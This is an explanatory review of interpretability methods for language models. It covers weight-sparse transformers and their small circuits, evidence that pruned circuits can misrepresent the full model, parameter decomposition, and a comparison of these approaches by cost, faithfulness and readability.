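In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new models that are easier to interpret, rather than approximating a finished one. The models, developed at OpenAI, resemble GPT-2 but were trained only on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of entries that could remain. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

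Training a model with few nonzero weights can make most of its connection weights exactly zero. In an ordinary model, a neuron's output vector has hundreds or thousands of nonzero entries, so its dot product with another neuron's input weights is almost never exactly zero. If each neuron instead wrote to three of the 1,000 entries in the residual stream and read from three, all chosen at random, one neuron would write to an entry that another reads only about 0.9% of the time. All other connection weights would be exactly zero. Individual entries of the stream can also acquire meanings, because rotating the stream would destroy the sparsity.

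To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learned which units they could mean-ablate while keeping the loss on that task below a target. They used 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node can be a neuron, an entry that a unit reads or writes, or part of an attention head. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The main components have 41 connections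 to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for two. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and that a long nested list should dilute the average so that the model closes it only once. The full model made both mistakes. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because someone who knew only that the model usually counts brackets correctly would not have predicted them. But the six main components of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers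 doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without the task.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the nonzero weights in MLP layers one at a time. They removed a weight and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, based on the passages where predictions changed most. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight where it applied undid at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, that undoes 80% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss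 0.009 above normal, that undoes only 10%.

| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense), varied text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same architecture. Sparsity makes a clear difference, but at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in each sparse model still have no reliable rule. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

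Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

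A post about this work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that weight sparsity is a simple way to be certain that a model has no interference weights. It mentions an alternative, Jacobian SAEs, which encourage sparse connections between learned features without retraining the model.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They then used the sparse model to change the signal for quotation mark type in a four-layer dense model, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

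### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the circuits didn't show how the full model works.

One test of the pruning method used a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit was larger, but the method shouldn't have found a small circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

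Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second name. Yet many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on those sentences. Repeating the pruning from different random starting points produced circuits that behaved completely differently.

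Some nodes also changed meaning. One node responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the original. In another circuit, a head that attended strongly to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all tokens in the pruned model.

Normalisation is part of the reason. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation step magnifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can look sufficient. When Drori kept the denominators at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger. These circuits matched the full model's behaviour on same-gender sentences better in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so this didn't solve the problem.

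These results don't refute Gao and colleagues' explanations. Drori set pruned activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their mean, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. The bracket circuit also made correct predictions about the full model. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that training sparse models is a mistake.

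The lesson extends to dense models. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition points out that if we ablate enough units, we can choose a set whose effects cancel, so that the circuit gives the right answer by accident. The commenter suspects that recent work on neuron circuits has the same problem but hasn't checked. Arora and colleagues' circuits are probably less vulnerable, because their method ranks neurons by a fixed score instead of searching for the set that works best. The commenter recommends also testing a circuit while ablating subsets of the units outside it, chosen either at random or to hurt performance.

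### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to study attention in a small model, writes a model's weights as a sum of simpler components:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

The aim is for each input to need only a few components, so that deleting the others barely changes the output. Because the components add up to the original weights, there is no separate network that could learn a different mechanism.

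The hard part is deciding which components an input needs. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which estimates each component's contribution to the output. The same group then developed stochastic parameter decomposition, which deletes random selections of components during training. According to the comment on Drori's post, they switched because simple ablations can mislead about causes. They later trained against an adversary that searches for the most damaging selection. The adversary must use one deletion scheme for a whole batch of texts, since otherwise it could break even a correct decomposition by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

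Products between components can still interfere. Suppose two successive layers each copy a two-dimensional stream unchanged. Each layer's matrix is exactly the sum of three pieces, each of which reads and writes one of three directions 120 degrees apart, with a strength of two thirds. But, as in the earlier identity circuit with three features, each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two, so the products between the two layers' pieces falsely suggest inhibition.

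The split also fails the deletion test. If the input is one unit of the first direction, the matching piece outputs only 0.67, and the other two pieces together supply the other 0.33. Training would penalise this and might produce two pieces at right angles instead. But if a model has more components than its stream has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, just as features' directions do.

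Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also object that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective instead of the model's own computation. They avoid this problem by studying the original weights of sparse models, but their results for dense models show why others want to decompose the weights first.

### Cost, faithfulness and readability

| Approach | Extra training | Relation to the original model | Readability |
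|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | None | Exact | Some neurons are clear, but many respond to unrelated things |
| Neuron groups | One factorisation per layer | Approximate activations, built from the model's own neurons | Most groups match a concept |
| Separate transcoders | A wide network for each MLP layer | Approximate, with errors at every layer | Features are mostly clear, but paths are long |
| Cross-layer transcoders | One large network for the whole model | Approximate, and may merge or skip steps | Shorter paths, but graphs still take expert work |
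| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the cost of an equally capable dense model | Exact for the sparse model, which is a different model | Very small circuits for simple tasks |
| Parameter decomposition | A learned split of the weights | Components add up to the original weights | Promising in small models, but products can interfere |

An investigator who wants to explain one neuron in an existing model can reasonably start with ordinary neurons, because their connection weights are exact and take almost no compute to calculate. If the upstream neurons are hard to label, the next step can be to group them, which takes little compute and keeps the link to the original connection weights. Transcoders are worth the extra effort when the investigator will study many behaviours in the same model, or when someone has already trained one. Before interpreting a transcoder's features, the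 investigator should check how much of the target neuron's input comes from reconstruction errors.

Weight-sparse models are better suited to studying what a complete circuit can look like. They can suggest mechanisms to look for in a dense model, but showing that the dense model uses those mechanisms requires bridges or similar evidence.
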